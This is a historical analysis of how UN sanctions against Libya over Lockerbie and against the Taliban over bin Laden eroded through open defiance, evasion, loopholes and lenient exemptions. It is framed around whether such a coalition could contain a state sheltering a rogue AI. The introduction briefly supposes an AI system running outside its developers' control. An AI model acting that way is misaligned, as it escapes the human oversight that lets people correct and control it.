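# How Sanctions Coalitions Against a Harboring State Erode, and What That Means for Containing an AI Haven

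## The sanctions on Libya and the Taliban

Sanctions are restrictions that governments place on dealings with a foreign state or authority to change its conduct. They include bans on arms sales or flights and orders that banks freeze money. The state that imposes them is the sender, and the state or authority they are aimed at is the target. When many states sanction the same target, they form a sanctions coalition, usually with a primary sender that leads and secondary senders that join it. Some members join by choice, while others must take part because the United Nations Security Council has bound them to.

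A harboring state shelters a person, group or system that others demand it surrender or shut down. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya from 1992 over two men charged with bombing an airliner, and on the Taliban, the movement that then ruled most of Afghanistan, from 1999 over Osama bin Laden. A state might one day shelter a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that runs outside the control of its developers and of any responsible authority. A state that sheltered such a system, or the computers it ran on, and refused to shut it down would be an AI haven. How other governments behaved in the Libyan and Afghan cases bears on whether a sanctions coalition could contain an AI haven.

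### How UN sanctions bind states

The legal basis for the sanctions is the United Nations Charter, mainly Chapter VII. The Security Council first determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. Under Article 41 it may then order measures short of armed force, including cutting off trade, transport and communications and severing diplomatic relations. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

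Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 103 gives their obligations under the Charter priority over those under other treaties. A government therefore cannot justify ignoring the sanctions by citing an aviation agreement it signed with the target years before.

Libya challenged this arrangement almost at once, suing the United Kingdom at the International Court of Justice on 3 March 1992 under the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation. The convention obliges a state that does not extradite a suspect to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Libya argued that it had done so, that its law forbade the extradition of Libyan nationals, and that Britain had no right to coerce it into doing more. Three days after the hearings closed, the Security Council adopted its first sanctions resolution.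 In *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), the court then declined by eleven votes to five to grant Libya interim protection. The judges held that, on a preliminary view, the duty in Article 25 of the UN Charter extended to the new resolution, and that under Article 103 it prevailed over the Montreal Convention. They left the final legal question open, but their decision made it fairly clear that governments had to comply in the meantime.

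The duty to carry out sanctions falls mainly on states other than the target. A flight ban on Libya, for example, requires countries such as Egypt, Italy and Ghana to refuse landing permits. Security Council Report's *Sanctions Committees* (2006) lists border and customs officers, bank regulators, aviation security and immigration staff among the officials who have to act for sanctions to take effect. If they do nothing, the Council has few ways to make them act. Ian Hurd's *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (2005) points out that Chapter VII sanctions are legally binding, but that the Council cannot force governments to implement them and so depends on their willingness. The Charter does allow the General Assembly, on the Council's recommendation, to expel a member that persistently violates the Charter's principles, but expulsion is a very severe penalty to threaten over a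 landing permit. The Charter also does not promise to compensate members for their losses. Under Article 50, a state that suffers special economic problems from applying sanctions has only a right to consult the Council about them.

A sanctions committee supervises the measures day to day. *UN sanctions*, from UN News, describes these committees as subsidiary bodies on which all fifteen Council members sit. A committee reads states' reports on what they have done, asks for more information, looks into alleged violations and recommends a response. In some cases it also decides which people, companies or aircraft the sanctions cover. It has no police of its own, and in both the Libyan and Taliban cases it received few reports from states. The UN Secretary-General had received 55 replies by the deadline of 15 May 1992 for reporting on the first Libyan measures. By the end of October 2001, more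 than nine months after the wider Taliban sanctions took effect, 64 of the UN's 189 member states had reported on them. A state that did not reply may still have applied the measures, but the committee had no easy way to tell.

Committees also grant exemptions, which permit something that the sanctions would otherwise forbid, normally on humanitarian grounds. The committee for the Taliban sanctions describes a large one in its *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1267 (1999)* (2002). In January 2001 the Taliban asked to send pilgrims to Mecca for the Hajj on Ariana Afghan Airlines, the national carrier, which they ran. The committee authorized 102 round trips to take 13,600 pilgrims from Kabul and Kandahar to Jeddah. The airline had to clear any change of schedule or aircraft in advance, and inspectors had to check each plane on departure, during its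 refueling stop at Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates, and on arrival. The committee approved 33 more round trips within the week.

Other requests failed. The *Report of the Secretary-General on the humanitarian implications of the measures imposed* (2001) mentions that Ariana asked to fly an Antonov aircraft to Karachi for maintenance that February. The request was refused, and the airline's technicians had to overhaul the engine in Afghanistan.

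### Libya

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. In November 1991 Scotland's chief law officer, the Lord Advocate, charged two Libyan nationals with planting it. In a joint declaration on 27 November, which the International Court of Justice quotes in its order, the British and American governments demanded that Libya surrender for trial everyone charged with the crime, accept responsibility for the acts of its officials, disclose all it knew, and pay compensation. France, which was investigating the bombing of a French airliner, UTA flight 772, joined them in a further demand that Libya give up terrorism altogether. The Security Council took up these requests in resolution 731 of January 1992, which urged Libya to respond but imposed no sanctions.

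Libya did not hand the men over. On 31 March 1992 the Council adopted resolution 748 (1992), which took effect on 15 April. Its main measure was a flight ban, which required all states to refuse take-off, landing and overflight to any aircraft flying to or from Libya unless the committee had approved the flight for significant humanitarian need. States also had to stop supplying Libya with aircraft and parts, stop servicing or certifying Libyan planes or issuing new insurance for them, and close the offices of Libyan Arab Airlines. They could not provide Libya with weapons, military vehicles, spare parts or military training, or keep military advisers there. They also had to reduce the number and rank of staff at Libyan embassies and consulates and control the movements of those who stayed.

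Five years later, the Security Council still had to clarify what the flight ban covered. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Says Libya's Decision to Resume International Flights Is Violation* (1997), Libya had turned away Steve Fossett, an American trying to circle the world in a balloon, citing the embargo. When a US spokesman criticized the refusal, Libya replied that it would open its airspace to everyone and resume its own international flights. The Council answered that the resolution had never prohibited flights over Libya, but that any international flight to or from the country would violate it.

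Support for the measures was thin from the start. Ten Council members voted in favor, one more than the Charter requires. None voted against, but Cape Verde, China, India, Morocco and Zimbabwe abstained. The measures still bound the abstainers, as well as states without a seat on the Council, which included most of Africa. In 1998 African governments jointly declared that they would no longer observe the flight ban.

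The Council tightened the sanctions on 11 November 1993 with resolution 883, which required states to freeze some Libyan assets abroad and stop the transfer of certain oil equipment and technology. Oil exports stayed legal, and MEES noted in *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Libya* (1993) that the measures did not directly obstruct them, although a shortage of components for terminals and refineries might eventually hamper them.

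The Council's sanctions left out crude oil, which made up 85 percent of the value of Libya's exports in 1991. Hurd explains that the Council left the trade alone because Italy, Spain, Germany and France bought so much of the oil. A UN oil embargo would have cost the United States little more, since it had banned Libyan oil in 1982 and had applied comprehensive sanctions of its own since 1986. The cost would have fallen on European members of the coalition. The Council settled on measures that most members could apply fairly cheaply, but these left Libya its main source of income.

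Libya handed over the two suspects in April 1999. The Council suspended the sanctions that year and formally ended them in 2003.

### The Taliban

The Taliban were an unusual target because the UN did not recognize them as a government. Inter Press Service reported in 1999 that they had ruled most of Afghanistan since 1996. By the end of 2000, they held about 90 percent of the country. They were hosting Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaida. The United States had indicted him for crimes including the bombings of its embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam on 7 August 1998, and had asked the Taliban to surrender him.

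The Security Council made that request an international demand in resolution 1267 (1999), adopted unanimously on 15 October 1999. The Taliban were to turn bin Laden over to a country that had indicted him, or to one that would either send him to such a country or bring him to justice itself. If they had not done so by 14 November, all states would have to deny take-off and landing to aircraft that the Taliban owned, leased or operated, freeze Taliban funds, and keep further funds from reaching the movement. The committee would designate the aircraft and funds covered.

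The measures took effect when the deadline passed, but they were narrow. The ban applied only to the Taliban's own aircraft, so foreign airlines could still land in Kabul. Inter Press Service reported that Ariana was by then flying abroad only to the United Arab Emirates.

The Council went considerably further on 19 December 2000 with resolution 1333 (2000), which came into force a month later. It repeated the demand for bin Laden and added another, that the Taliban close all terrorist training camps. The measures were as follows:

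- **Arms.** States had to prevent the supply of weapons, military equipment and military training to Taliban-held territory, and withdraw any officials or personnel advising the Taliban on military matters. The embargo did not cover the parts of Afghanistan that the Taliban's opponents held.
- **Flights.** The ban now took in any aircraft flying to or from Taliban-held territory, whoever operated it, with exemptions for relief work, the Hajj and peace talks.
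- **Offices.** States had to close all Taliban offices and all Ariana offices on their soil.
- **Money.** States had to freeze the assets of bin Laden and of the people and organizations associated with him, including al-Qaida.
- **Chemicals.** States had to stop sales of acetic anhydride, which heroin producers use to process opium.
- **Travel and diplomatic staff.** The Council urged states to restrict the entry of senior Taliban officials and to reduce the staff of Taliban missions.

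The Council only "urges" states to limit Taliban travel and missions, so a government that kept admitting Taliban ministers broke no binding order. The measures on arms, flights, offices, money and chemicals are binding under Article 25 because the Council "decides" that states shall carry them out.

The previous year's consensus had also weakened slightly. The United States and Russia co-sponsored the resolution, which passed by thirteen votes to none, with China and Malaysia abstaining (Arms Control Association, 2001). Both abstainers had voted for the 1999 measures.

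Neither resolution banned ordinary trade, so the Secretary-General's report calls the measures "limited sanctions". Merchants could lawfully truck flour, fuel or household goods into Taliban territory and buy goods there for export. Afghanistan could hardly have fed itself without this trade. In 2000 it harvested about 1.8 million tons of cereals, 2.1 million tons less than it needed. Some of the trade and money that reached the Taliban through Pakistan and the Gulf was therefore forbidden, but much of it was legal.

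The Taliban never surrendered bin Laden. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an American-led coalition went to war against them and al-Qaida, and the war made the sanctions outdated. By mid-December the sanctions committee had advised the Council that its maps of Taliban-held territory were obsolete or soon would be.

| Resolution | Adopted | Main demand | Measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
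| 748 (Libya) | 31 March 1992 | Surrender the two Lockerbie suspects | Flights, arms, diplomatic staff | Libya handed them over in April 1999; sanctions suspended in 1999, ended in 2003 |
| 883 (Libya) | 11 November 1993 | As in 748 | Some assets and oil equipment; oil exports stayed legal | As for 748 |
| 1267 (Taliban) | 15 October 1999 | Surrender Osama bin Laden | Taliban aircraft and funds | The Taliban never surrendered him |
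| 1333 (Taliban) | 19 December 2000 | Surrender bin Laden and close training camps | Arms, all flights, offices, bin Laden's assets, a heroin chemical; travel limits urged only | As for 1267; war overtook the sanctions in late 2001 |

Each of these coalitions legally included every member of the United Nations, and no member could lawfully leave until the Security Council released it. But each depended on governments with little stake in the dispute, which had to keep turning away aircraft and blocking accounts for years, at their own expense and with almost no penalty if they stopped.

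## Open defiance, evasion and lawful exceptions

Members of a sanctions coalition can fall short in several ways, and some conduct that looks like falling short is lawful. Most of this conduct can be classified by whether it is public or hidden and whether a government or a private party is responsible, but neither distinction determines whether it breaks the rules.

| Conduct | What happens | Who acts | Public or hidden | Breach? |
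|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open defiance | A state publicly refuses to apply sanctions that bind it | Government | Public | Yes |
| Backsliding | A secondary sender withdraws from sanctions it had agreed to apply | Government | Either | Only if the sanctions were binding |
| Evasion | Someone conceals dealings that the sanctions forbid | Usually a private party, sometimes a government | Hidden | Yes |
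| Toleration | A government chooses not to stop evasion it knows about | Government | Usually hidden | Yes, if it had a duty to stop it |
| Use of a gap | Someone does a thing that the wording does not cover | Either | Either | No |
| Approved exemption | The sanctions committee permits something otherwise forbidden | Either, on application | Usually public | No |

The distinction between governments and private parties is standard. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, separates defection by private actors seeking profit from backsliding by states, which agree to cooperate and later face incentives to stop. Whether the conduct is public matters just as much, because secret and announced breaches do different kinds of damage.

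Backsliding and open defiance can overlap, but backsliding requires an earlier agreement. Dropping a voluntary embargo after joining it is backsliding, though it breaks no law. A state can also defy sanctions without backsliding if the Security Council bound it against its wishes. Zimbabwe, which had abstained on the Libyan flight ban, is close to a pure example. In November 1998 its president, Robert Mugabe, violated the ban by flying to Tripoli. Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, commended him for his "courage", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Mugabe defies Libya ban* (1998). Libyan television linked the visit to a decision by the Organization of African Unity, the continent's main regional body, to stop honoring the sanctions.

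Outsiders find it harder to tell evasion from a government's toleration of it. The Council's resolutions bind states, which must stop their nationals, and anyone on their territory, from supplying forbidden goods. If a company smuggled aircraft parts to Libya, it was evading the sanctions, and its government was at fault only if it had failed to act. A government that knew and did nothing can usually claim that it lacked evidence or staff.

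That excuse is weaker in some cases. Hurd's *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* cites American and British complaints from 1996 that Libyan Arab Airlines still had offices open in several cities, and that Libya had increased its diplomatic staff in some places. The host governments had not publicly refused to apply the sanctions, but airline offices are easy to find, so toleration is the closest description.

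### Hard cases

Nelson Mandela, then president of South Africa, visited Tripoli in October 1997 without flying there. According to The Irish Times' *Mandela begins visit to Gadafy despite concern about sanctions*, he went to Tunisia, took a helicopter from the island of Djerba to the frontier at Ras Adjir, and traveled the last 160 kilometers by road in a convoy of fifty vehicles. The UN Security Council had banned flights to Libya but not road travel, so the journey technically complied if the helicopter landed on the Tunisian side. The Irish Times called Ras Adjir a Libyan town, but the Los Angeles Times' *Mandela Visit to Libya Gives Kadafi a Boost* reported that Mandela crossed the border by motorcade, which suggests that he landed in Tunisia. Neither newspaper quoted any American official alleging a breach. Washington objected to the visit itself, which it thought would give Libya comfort.

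One banner along Mandela's route in Libya called his visit "a devastating blow to America". Mandela said the sanctions punished ordinary Libyans, and his foreign minister said they should be lifted. *US, UK stance on Libya challenged* (Edmunds, 1997) reported that the foreign ministry's chief legal adviser thought Libya was entitled to refuse extradition, and described Mandela as challenging the moral legitimacy of the Security Council's resolutions. Mandela returned to Libya later that month on his way home from a summit in Edinburgh.

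Mandela's drive to Libya counts as using a gap in the sanctions, but it was also a kind of compliance. He sympathized with Libya, was grateful to Qaddafi for his support in the struggle against apartheid, and disliked the sanctions, yet he still went by road because of the flight ban. In March 1999 the UN gave him an exemption to fly directly to Tripoli for talks on the Lockerbie case, as the Mail & Guardian's *Mandela to Address Tripoli Rally* (1999) reported.

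Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, had also visited Libya many times since 1992, always by road, before he flew there on 9 July 1998. Qaddafi had had a hip operation three days earlier, and Egypt presented the trip as a visit to check on his health, with a medical team on board. The sanctions committee had approved the flight the day before. It had never before approved such a flight, according to the Associated Press' *Mubarak gets U.N. exemption to fly to Libya* (1998). The Irish Times' *Mubarak arrives with doctors for Gadafy* quoted a diplomat who said, "Of course it's a scam," and added that there was no way to oppose it. Hurd notes that the committee was under pressure because it knew Mubarak would probably go anyway.

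Egypt did not violate the ban, because the committee had approved an exemption for the flight. Libya called it a violation anyway, and three wire services made the same mistake. The UN spokesman, Fred Eckhard, had to correct them. "That's just plain wrong," he said in the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1998). When a reporter asked on what grounds the committee had agreed, Eckhard referred the question to the committee. A foreign president's visit to a patient already in the care of Libyan doctors hardly met the test of "significant humanitarian need". The committee kept Egypt within the rules by reading them loosely, which weakened the ban even though no member had broken it.

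The committee was less accommodating in February 1999, when Egypt notified it that the foreign minister, Amr Moussa, would fly from Cairo to Tripoli and back. In the committee, the United States blocked the flight and Britain asked whether it had a humanitarian motive. The Mail & Guardian's *Egypt Busts Sanctions* (1999) reports that Moussa went anyway. His flight was much like the other Egyptian journey, and only the committee's response made it unlawful. It counts as open defiance, although Egypt had acknowledged the committee by notifying it first.

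It can also be hard to decide whether conduct is public. In May 1997 Qaddafi flew to Niger and Nigeria with what the Mail & Guardian's *Libya violates sanctions* (1997) called a flotilla of aircraft. The committee ruled that the flights breached the sanctions. Libya described the journey as religious, and both host governments denied any knowing violation. The flights were visible to everyone, but neither host had publicly refused to apply the ban. Defiance is open only when a government stands by its refusal, because a government that denies a breach, even implausibly, concedes that the rule applies to it.

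### What Libya publicized and what it hid

Libya publicized other states' defiance of the sanctions but tried to conceal its own smuggling. Hurd observes that whenever a state violated the sanctions or publicly questioned them, Libya broadcast the fact as widely as it could. By 1998 Qaddafi's speeches routinely included long lists of thanks to sympathetic governments and organizations. That July, after three African leaders had flown in, Libya called on Arab states to join them in ignoring the embargo, as MEES's *Libya Urges Arabs To Defy Embargo* (1998) reported. Over the same years, Libya ran an active smuggling program through cooperative foreign companies.

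The contrast makes sense given what Libya gained from each. Hurd found no evidence that the flights carried significant cargoes of forbidden industrial or military goods. A presidential visit was useful mainly because it showed other governments that a fellow member thought the Council was wrong and was willing to say so publicly. Open defiance of this kind challenges the authority of the sanctions but does little to supply the target with spare parts.

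Smuggling supplies goods and depends on secrecy. Publicity would have shown customs officers and prosecutors where to look. It would also have hurt Libya's case abroad, because Libya was presenting itself as the party that respected international law. The companies involved did not object to the Council's authority and had no reason to challenge it.

Enforcers must also decide whether to complain about violations publicly. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicizing violations can weaken a rule. A government that learns how many others are breaking it expects less disgrace if it does the same, and may also feel threatened by a particular violation and respond in kind. Using declassified documents on American handling of nuclear proliferation, they found that US leaders obscured a violation when they believed it was irreversible and would lead other states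 to break the rules. Otherwise the leaders shared what they knew, to reassure other states and organize punishment. Too much concealment could undermine confidence that anyone was enforcing the rules.

American officials seem to have reasoned similarly about Libya. They sometimes ignored violations because they feared that raising them in the committee would increase support for Libya. Hurd gives the example of Libya flying pilgrims to Saudi Arabia in 1995 without permission. But an enforcer's silence works best when few others know about the violation. Libya announced the flights on television, so American officials could avoid a quarrel in the committee but could not keep other governments from finding out. Exposure is more promising against smuggling, since a government can often stop a company once it knows what the company is doing.

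### Three measures of erosion

Erosion is a decline over time in how fully coalition members apply the sanctions. Observers can look for it in legal membership (the states that the sanctions bind or that joined voluntarily), compliance (how fully those states carry out the measures), and the losses the sanctions cause the target. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

Compliance with the sanctions against Libya fell while they were in force, although the coalition's legal membership did not shrink. Hurd judges that states respected the sanctions relatively well at first, even Egypt, Iran and several North African countries that might have been expected to resist. Isolated violations then accumulated, and by 1998 African leaders were openly flying to Tripoli.

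Libya's total exports fell by 11 percent in 1992 and 24 percent in 1993. Hurd takes this as a sign that the sanctions disrupted Libya's trade, but they can explain at most part of the fall. The figures include Libya's lawful oil sales, so a change in the oil price would also have affected them. The asset freeze and the restrictions on oil equipment came only in November 1993, too late to account for much of that year's decline.

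The asset freeze also shows that full compliance with a sanction may do the target little harm. Libya had time to rearrange its finances before the freeze took effect, so a bank could obey the order completely and still find little to freeze. Conversely, the flights of 1998 reduced compliance but brought Libya almost no material benefit. In Afghanistan, much of the trade that sustained Taliban territory was legal, so even perfect compliance would not have stopped it.

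Membership is also a poor guide to cost because members differ greatly in how much they trade with the target. Drezner compiled trade figures for 110 observations of sanctions. In the ten with the most international cooperation, the primary sender accounted for about 21 percent of the target's trade on average, and all the senders together for about 56 percent, so most of the trade at stake was with the secondary senders. If a secondary sender with a large share of that trade leaves, the target may gain more than if a dozen states that hardly trade with it leave.

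### Why a count of violations misleads

The number of reported violations is an unreliable measure even of compliance. At the briefing where Eckhard corrected the reports about Mubarak, a correspondent said that around 23 delegations had been in Libya over the previous few days, and asked whether all those who flew had permission. Eckhard knew that Egypt did, and he knew of two unauthorized visits, by Niger and Chad. He could not say anything about the other delegations, some of which might have come lawfully by road, so the number of violations could have been anywhere from two to more than twenty.

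Counting aircraft would have been a worse way to measure erosion, because the UN had authorized many of the flights. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 748 (1992)* (1997) records that the committee approved 70 medical evacuation flights that year, up from 63 in 1996. The committee also let Egypt Air fly Libyan pilgrims to Jeddah on 45 flights and bring them back on another 45. Egypt had to supply the schedules and registration numbers in advance, no aircraft could be under Libyan ownership or control, and no Libyan body could profit.

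The committee approved 160 flights in a year for which it recorded only a handful of violations. A Libyan-registered aircraft flew to Accra in January, and another flew to Jeddah in March, ten days after the committee had approved the pilgrim flights to the same city. Qaddafi visited Niger and Nigeria in May. Libyan pilgrims already had a lawful way to travel, so breaching the sanctions may have been part of the Jeddah flight's purpose.

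Libya used the sanctions committee's procedures when they suited it. In the United Nations' *Security Council Committee on Libya Sanctions Reiterates Willingness to Facilitate Travel* (1998), the committee said the medical flights had worked well with Libya's cooperation, and that nobody had prevented an evacuation that followed the agreed arrangements. It offered to consider adding destinations. The flights were evidence that the sanctions system was working, even while Libya campaigned to end it.

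A tally of violations also counts a president's visit the same as a shipment of oil equipment, and it omits any shipment that nobody detects. It leaves out the landing permits that governments refused, although such refusals make up much of compliance in practice. A rising count may reflect more violations, closer inspection or better publicity. Libya had an interest in distorting the count in both directions, and it added Mubarak's lawful flight to the public record of violations while keeping its own smuggling out.

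## The African states' refusal to apply the Libya flight ban

Most governments applied the flight ban on Libya for about three years after it took effect in April 1992. *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* gives three reasons. Compliance cost other states little, because the Security Council had left oil out of the sanctions. The United States and Britain were ready to pressure governments that wavered. Many governments felt some duty to comply simply because the Council had followed its proper procedure. Libya could weaken only the third reason, and for years it argued that the Council had acted improperly. African governments eventually took up the argument.

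### From pilgrim flights to regional protest

Libya began defying the ban with unauthorized flights carrying pilgrims to the hajj, which Hurd dates to 1995. *LIBYA-UN* (1997), an Inter Press Service dispatch, gives 1994, but Cayman Compass' *Libya violates UN ban on air travel* (1997) counted three years of such flights by April 1997, which fits Hurd's date. Pilgrims were a shrewd choice because Saudi Arabia could hardly turn them away. In 1996 Arab leaders also let Qaddafi fly to Cairo for a summit. By August he was announcing that he would fly anywhere he wished, and the Council warned him not to (Zagaris 1996, *U.N. Council Warns Gadhafi to Comply with Sanctions*).

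In 1997 Libya tested the ban three times in four months. On 21 January a Libyan aircraft flew to Accra, Ghana. Eight days later the Council objected in a public statement, and the sanctions committee wrote to Ghana and Libya for an explanation. On 29 March another aircraft flew to Jeddah. The Council called this flight "totally unacceptable" (United Nations, *Security Council Calls Flight of Libyan Aircraft to Jeddah Clear Violation of Sanctions Regime*, 1997), and the committee reminded every UN member of its duties. Qaddafi then flew to Niger on 8 May and home from Nigeria on 10 May (UN Security Council, 1997). The committee met twice to establish the facts and ruled that these flights breached the sanctions, and the Council issued its third statement of the year on Libyan flights.

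In his *Letter dated 31 December 1997* (1997), the committee's chairman, Wlosowicz, reported no penalty for any government that had received the aircraft. Iraq, which was under separate UN sanctions, had followed Libya's example. The Cayman Compass reported that Iraq flew its own pilgrims to Saudi Arabia in April, its first breach of the air sanctions against it. American and British officials therefore had some reason to fear that leniency toward Libya would weaken sanctions elsewhere.

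Regional organizations soon began to openly approve flights that individual governments had been tolerating. On 21 September 1997 the 22 members of the Arab League agreed in Cairo not to apply the ban to humanitarian flights, pilgrimages or regional travel by Libyan leaders. IPS observed that this partly formalized a relaxation that had been under way for years. Four days later Robert Mugabe, then chairman of the Organization of African Unity (OAU), asked a special meeting of the Security Council to consider Libya's offer of a trial under Scottish law at the International Court of Justice in The Hague.

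Britain and the United States refused. The British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, complained that the Arab League's decision undermined the authority of all UN resolutions, and said a Scottish court could not legally sit outside Scotland. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, ruled out any compromise. But the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, thought the Libyan proposal deserved attention. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, declared the same day that the sanctions were "no longer justifiable". The Scottish lawyer Robert Black reproduces its communiqué in *International pressure led UK and USA to agree to neutral venue trial* (RB, 2015). The movement's ministers backed a trial in a neutral country chosen by the Council, a trial by Scottish judges at the court in The Hague, or a special tribunal there.

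Libya's legal position improved on 27 February 1998, when the International Court of Justice ruled that it had jurisdiction over Libya's case under the Montreal Convention. The judges did not decide whether Libya was right or whether the sanctions were valid, but many governments treated the ruling as a reason to suspend them. Thirty governments spoke in an open Security Council debate on 20 March, and many urged the Council to lift or reconsider the sanctions (United Nations, 1998). Ghana's delegate said the Council had to heed the wider membership "in order to retain its legitimacy". Egypt's delegate warned that the Council's perfunctory reviews of the sanctions could lead to a constitutional crisis.

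Malta made a more practical complaint, that the sanctions were hurting its business and travel links with Libya. Kuwait sympathized with the Libyan position but insisted that all states should carry out every Council resolution. A government's criticism of the sanctions therefore did not reliably predict whether it would break them.

In April, two Italian planes reportedly landed in Libya. Hurd counts the landings as the first European violation and as a sign of European impatience. That would have worried the sponsors, because Italy bought about a quarter of its imported oil from Libya. But the landings are weak evidence of Italian policy, since a private flight could have breached the ban without the Italian government deciding to defy it.

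### What the OAU decided

African heads of state and government met in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, from 8 to 10 June 1998. Their decision on Libya, numbered AHG/Dec.127, appears in the Organization of African Unity's *Declaration and Decisions Adopted by the Thirty-Fourth Ordinary Session of the Assembly* (1998). Later accounts, including Hurd's, tend to describe it as permission to ignore the flight ban from September. The text is more complicated, with three main provisions:

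- The leaders called on the Security Council to suspend the sanctions until the International Court of Justice had ruled on the dispute.
- With immediate effect, OAU members would stop applying sanctions that affected religious obligations, humanitarian emergencies or the OAU's own statutory business.
- From September, they would stop complying with resolutions 748 and 883 altogether if the United States and Britain refused, by July, to accept a trial in a neutral country.

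The exceptions that took effect immediately resembled the Arab League's, but they did not cover ordinary diplomacy. The Mail & Guardian's *OAU ready to defy UN* (1998) reported that the recommendation before the leaders when the summit opened was to allow both diplomatic and humanitarian flights. Under the final text, a president could fly to Tripoli before September only for religious or humanitarian purposes or on OAU business.

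The threatened general refusal covered far more than flights, since the two resolutions also dealt with weapons, embassy staff, Libyan assets and oil equipment. The ultimatum had two dates, the Council's scheduled review of the sanctions in July and the start of the refusal in September. The leaders did not specify what would happen if the United States and Britain agreed in August, or who would decide whether the condition had been met.

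The African states also overstated their legal support, calling for a neutral trial "pursuant to the verdict of the International Court of Justice". The court had decided only that it could hear the case.

On 10 June 1998, the day the summit closed, Libya's ambassador to the UN, Abuzed Dorda, asked the Security Council to circulate the text of the decision as an official document (*Letter dated 10 June 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*, Dorda, 1998).

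### The argument from the UN Charter

The African leaders justified the general refusal by citing the losses that Libya and other African peoples had suffered, and by arguing that the sanctions resolutions violated Articles 27(3), 33 and 36(3) of the UN Charter.

Article 27(3) of the Charter requires any party to a dispute to abstain when the Council takes decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. If the United States, Britain and France were parties to a dispute with Libya, they should not have voted on it. All three voted for resolution 748, which passed with ten votes. Without them it would have had seven, two short of the nine it needed.

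The Council imposed the sanctions under Chapter VII, where the duty to abstain does not apply, and this weakens the argument. The rule fits resolution 731 better, since that resolution made a request to Libya and did not invoke Chapter VII. But the Council adopted it unanimously, so it would still have passed with twelve votes if three members had abstained.

Article 33 of the UN Charter requires the parties to a dispute likely to endanger international peace to first seek a peaceful solution, such as negotiation, arbitration or a court ruling. Article 36(3) says that the Security Council, when recommending how to settle a dispute, should consider that the parties should generally refer legal questions to the International Court of Justice. Libya had requested arbitration and then gone to the court, and African leaders could fairly point out that the United States and Britain had shown no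 interest in either. But both articles are in Chapter VI, and neither prevents the Council from acting under Chapter VII once it has found a threat to the peace. Article 36(3) also applies only to recommendations, and resolution 748 was an order.

All three arguments therefore depend on treating Lockerbie as a legal dispute about extradition. The Council, however, had found that Libya's failure to respond to its demands threatened international peace. The Charter assigns that judgment to the Council, though one can reasonably doubt the finding because the bombing was more than three years old when the sanctions began. The sponsors had also argued from the start that terrorism against civil aviation concerned every state.

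Articles 25 and 103 of the UN Charter put a state's duty to carry out the Security Council's decisions above any obligation to the OAU, so the OAU could not release its members from the sanctions by a vote.

African governments could also cite Article 25, under which members agree to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". This can be read to mean that a decision that breaches the Charter does not bind them. But nothing in the Charter allows each government to judge this for itself, and if governments could do so, sanctions would bind only those who agreed with them. The International Court of Justice might have settled whether the resolutions were valid, but the parties jointly withdrew the case in 2003 before it ruled on the question.

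The Council had the better of the legal argument, and African governments that flew to Libya without permission were in breach.

 An arguable case was still useful to them, because it let them present themselves as defenders of the Charter while they broke the ban.

### The flights of 1998

African leaders began breaking the ban before September. In early July, the UN spokesman knew of unauthorized visits by Niger and Chad. On 20 July, President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso flew into Tripoli. MEES reported that, according to diplomats on the sanctions committee, he had no permission. It counted three African leaders who had flown in by the end of the month.

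Compaoré had a better excuse than most. He had become OAU chairman at the end of the June summit, where leaders had told their Committee of Five, which was mediating in the dispute, to continue its work. He could plausibly have described a visit to Qaddafi as OAU business and claimed the immediate exception. This would have satisfied only the OAU. Under the UN's rules, a flight was lawful if the sanctions committee had approved it, as the committee had done for the Egyptian president's flight eleven days earlier.

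| Date in 1998 | Reported flights | Before or after the US-British offer of 24 August |
|---|---|---|
| April | Two Italian planes | Before |
| Early July | Niger and Chad | Before |
| 20 July | Burkina Faso (Blaise Compaoré) | Before |
| Early September | Sudan, Chad, Niger, Mali and the Central African Republic, then Gambia | After |
| 21 November | Zimbabwe (Robert Mugabe) | After |
| 25–26 December | Democratic Republic of the Congo (Laurent Kabila) | After |
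| 27 December | Uganda (Yoweri Museveni) | After |

The largest group came in September for the anniversary of the Libyan revolution. Hurd lists five countries, plus Gambia a few days later. On 14 September, Reuters put the number of leaders at seven and reported that no Arab country had followed the African example (reposted by Black in *Arab League set to back Libya on Lockerbie trial*, RB, 2017). Sudan belonged to both the Arab League and the OAU, so Reuters may have counted it only as African.

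These flights are hard to justify even under the OAU's own decision. An anniversary party was not a religious obligation, a humanitarian emergency or OAU business, so the leaders had to rely on the general refusal. But by September the United States and Britain had offered a trial in the Netherlands. The refusal could still take effect if the OAU's deadline was July, because the offer came too late, but not if it depended on the two governments still refusing in September. In the Organization of African Unity's *Letter dated 22 September 1998 from the Committee of Five* (1998), the committee wrote to the Security Council about the two governments' acceptance of a neutral trial, but the flights continued.

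Gambia also seems to have had a motive for its flight that had little to do with the Charter. Libya had paid Gambia's overdue contributions to the UN, and reports described the flight as a thank-you, as Hurd mentions in a footnote. Gambia broke the sanctions while it was one of the fifteen members of the Security Council, which was responsible for them, and it had held the Council's presidency in March. Libya reportedly paid Malawi's arrears too, in 1999, and Malawi then expressed support for Libya against "U.S.-British intransigence". In The Christian Science Monitor's *Col. Qaddafi seeks to lead new club*, a Western diplomat remarked that Qaddafi might find it easier to buy influence in Africa than among Arabs.

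The UN's response remained mild. At its review on 29 October, the UN Security Council (1998) heard from the chairman of the sanctions committee about compliance and efforts to make pilgrim flights easier. Its members again called on Libya to hand over the suspects. The Council also expressed concern about the growing number of violations. The Mail & Guardian reported that violations had risen sharply since September.

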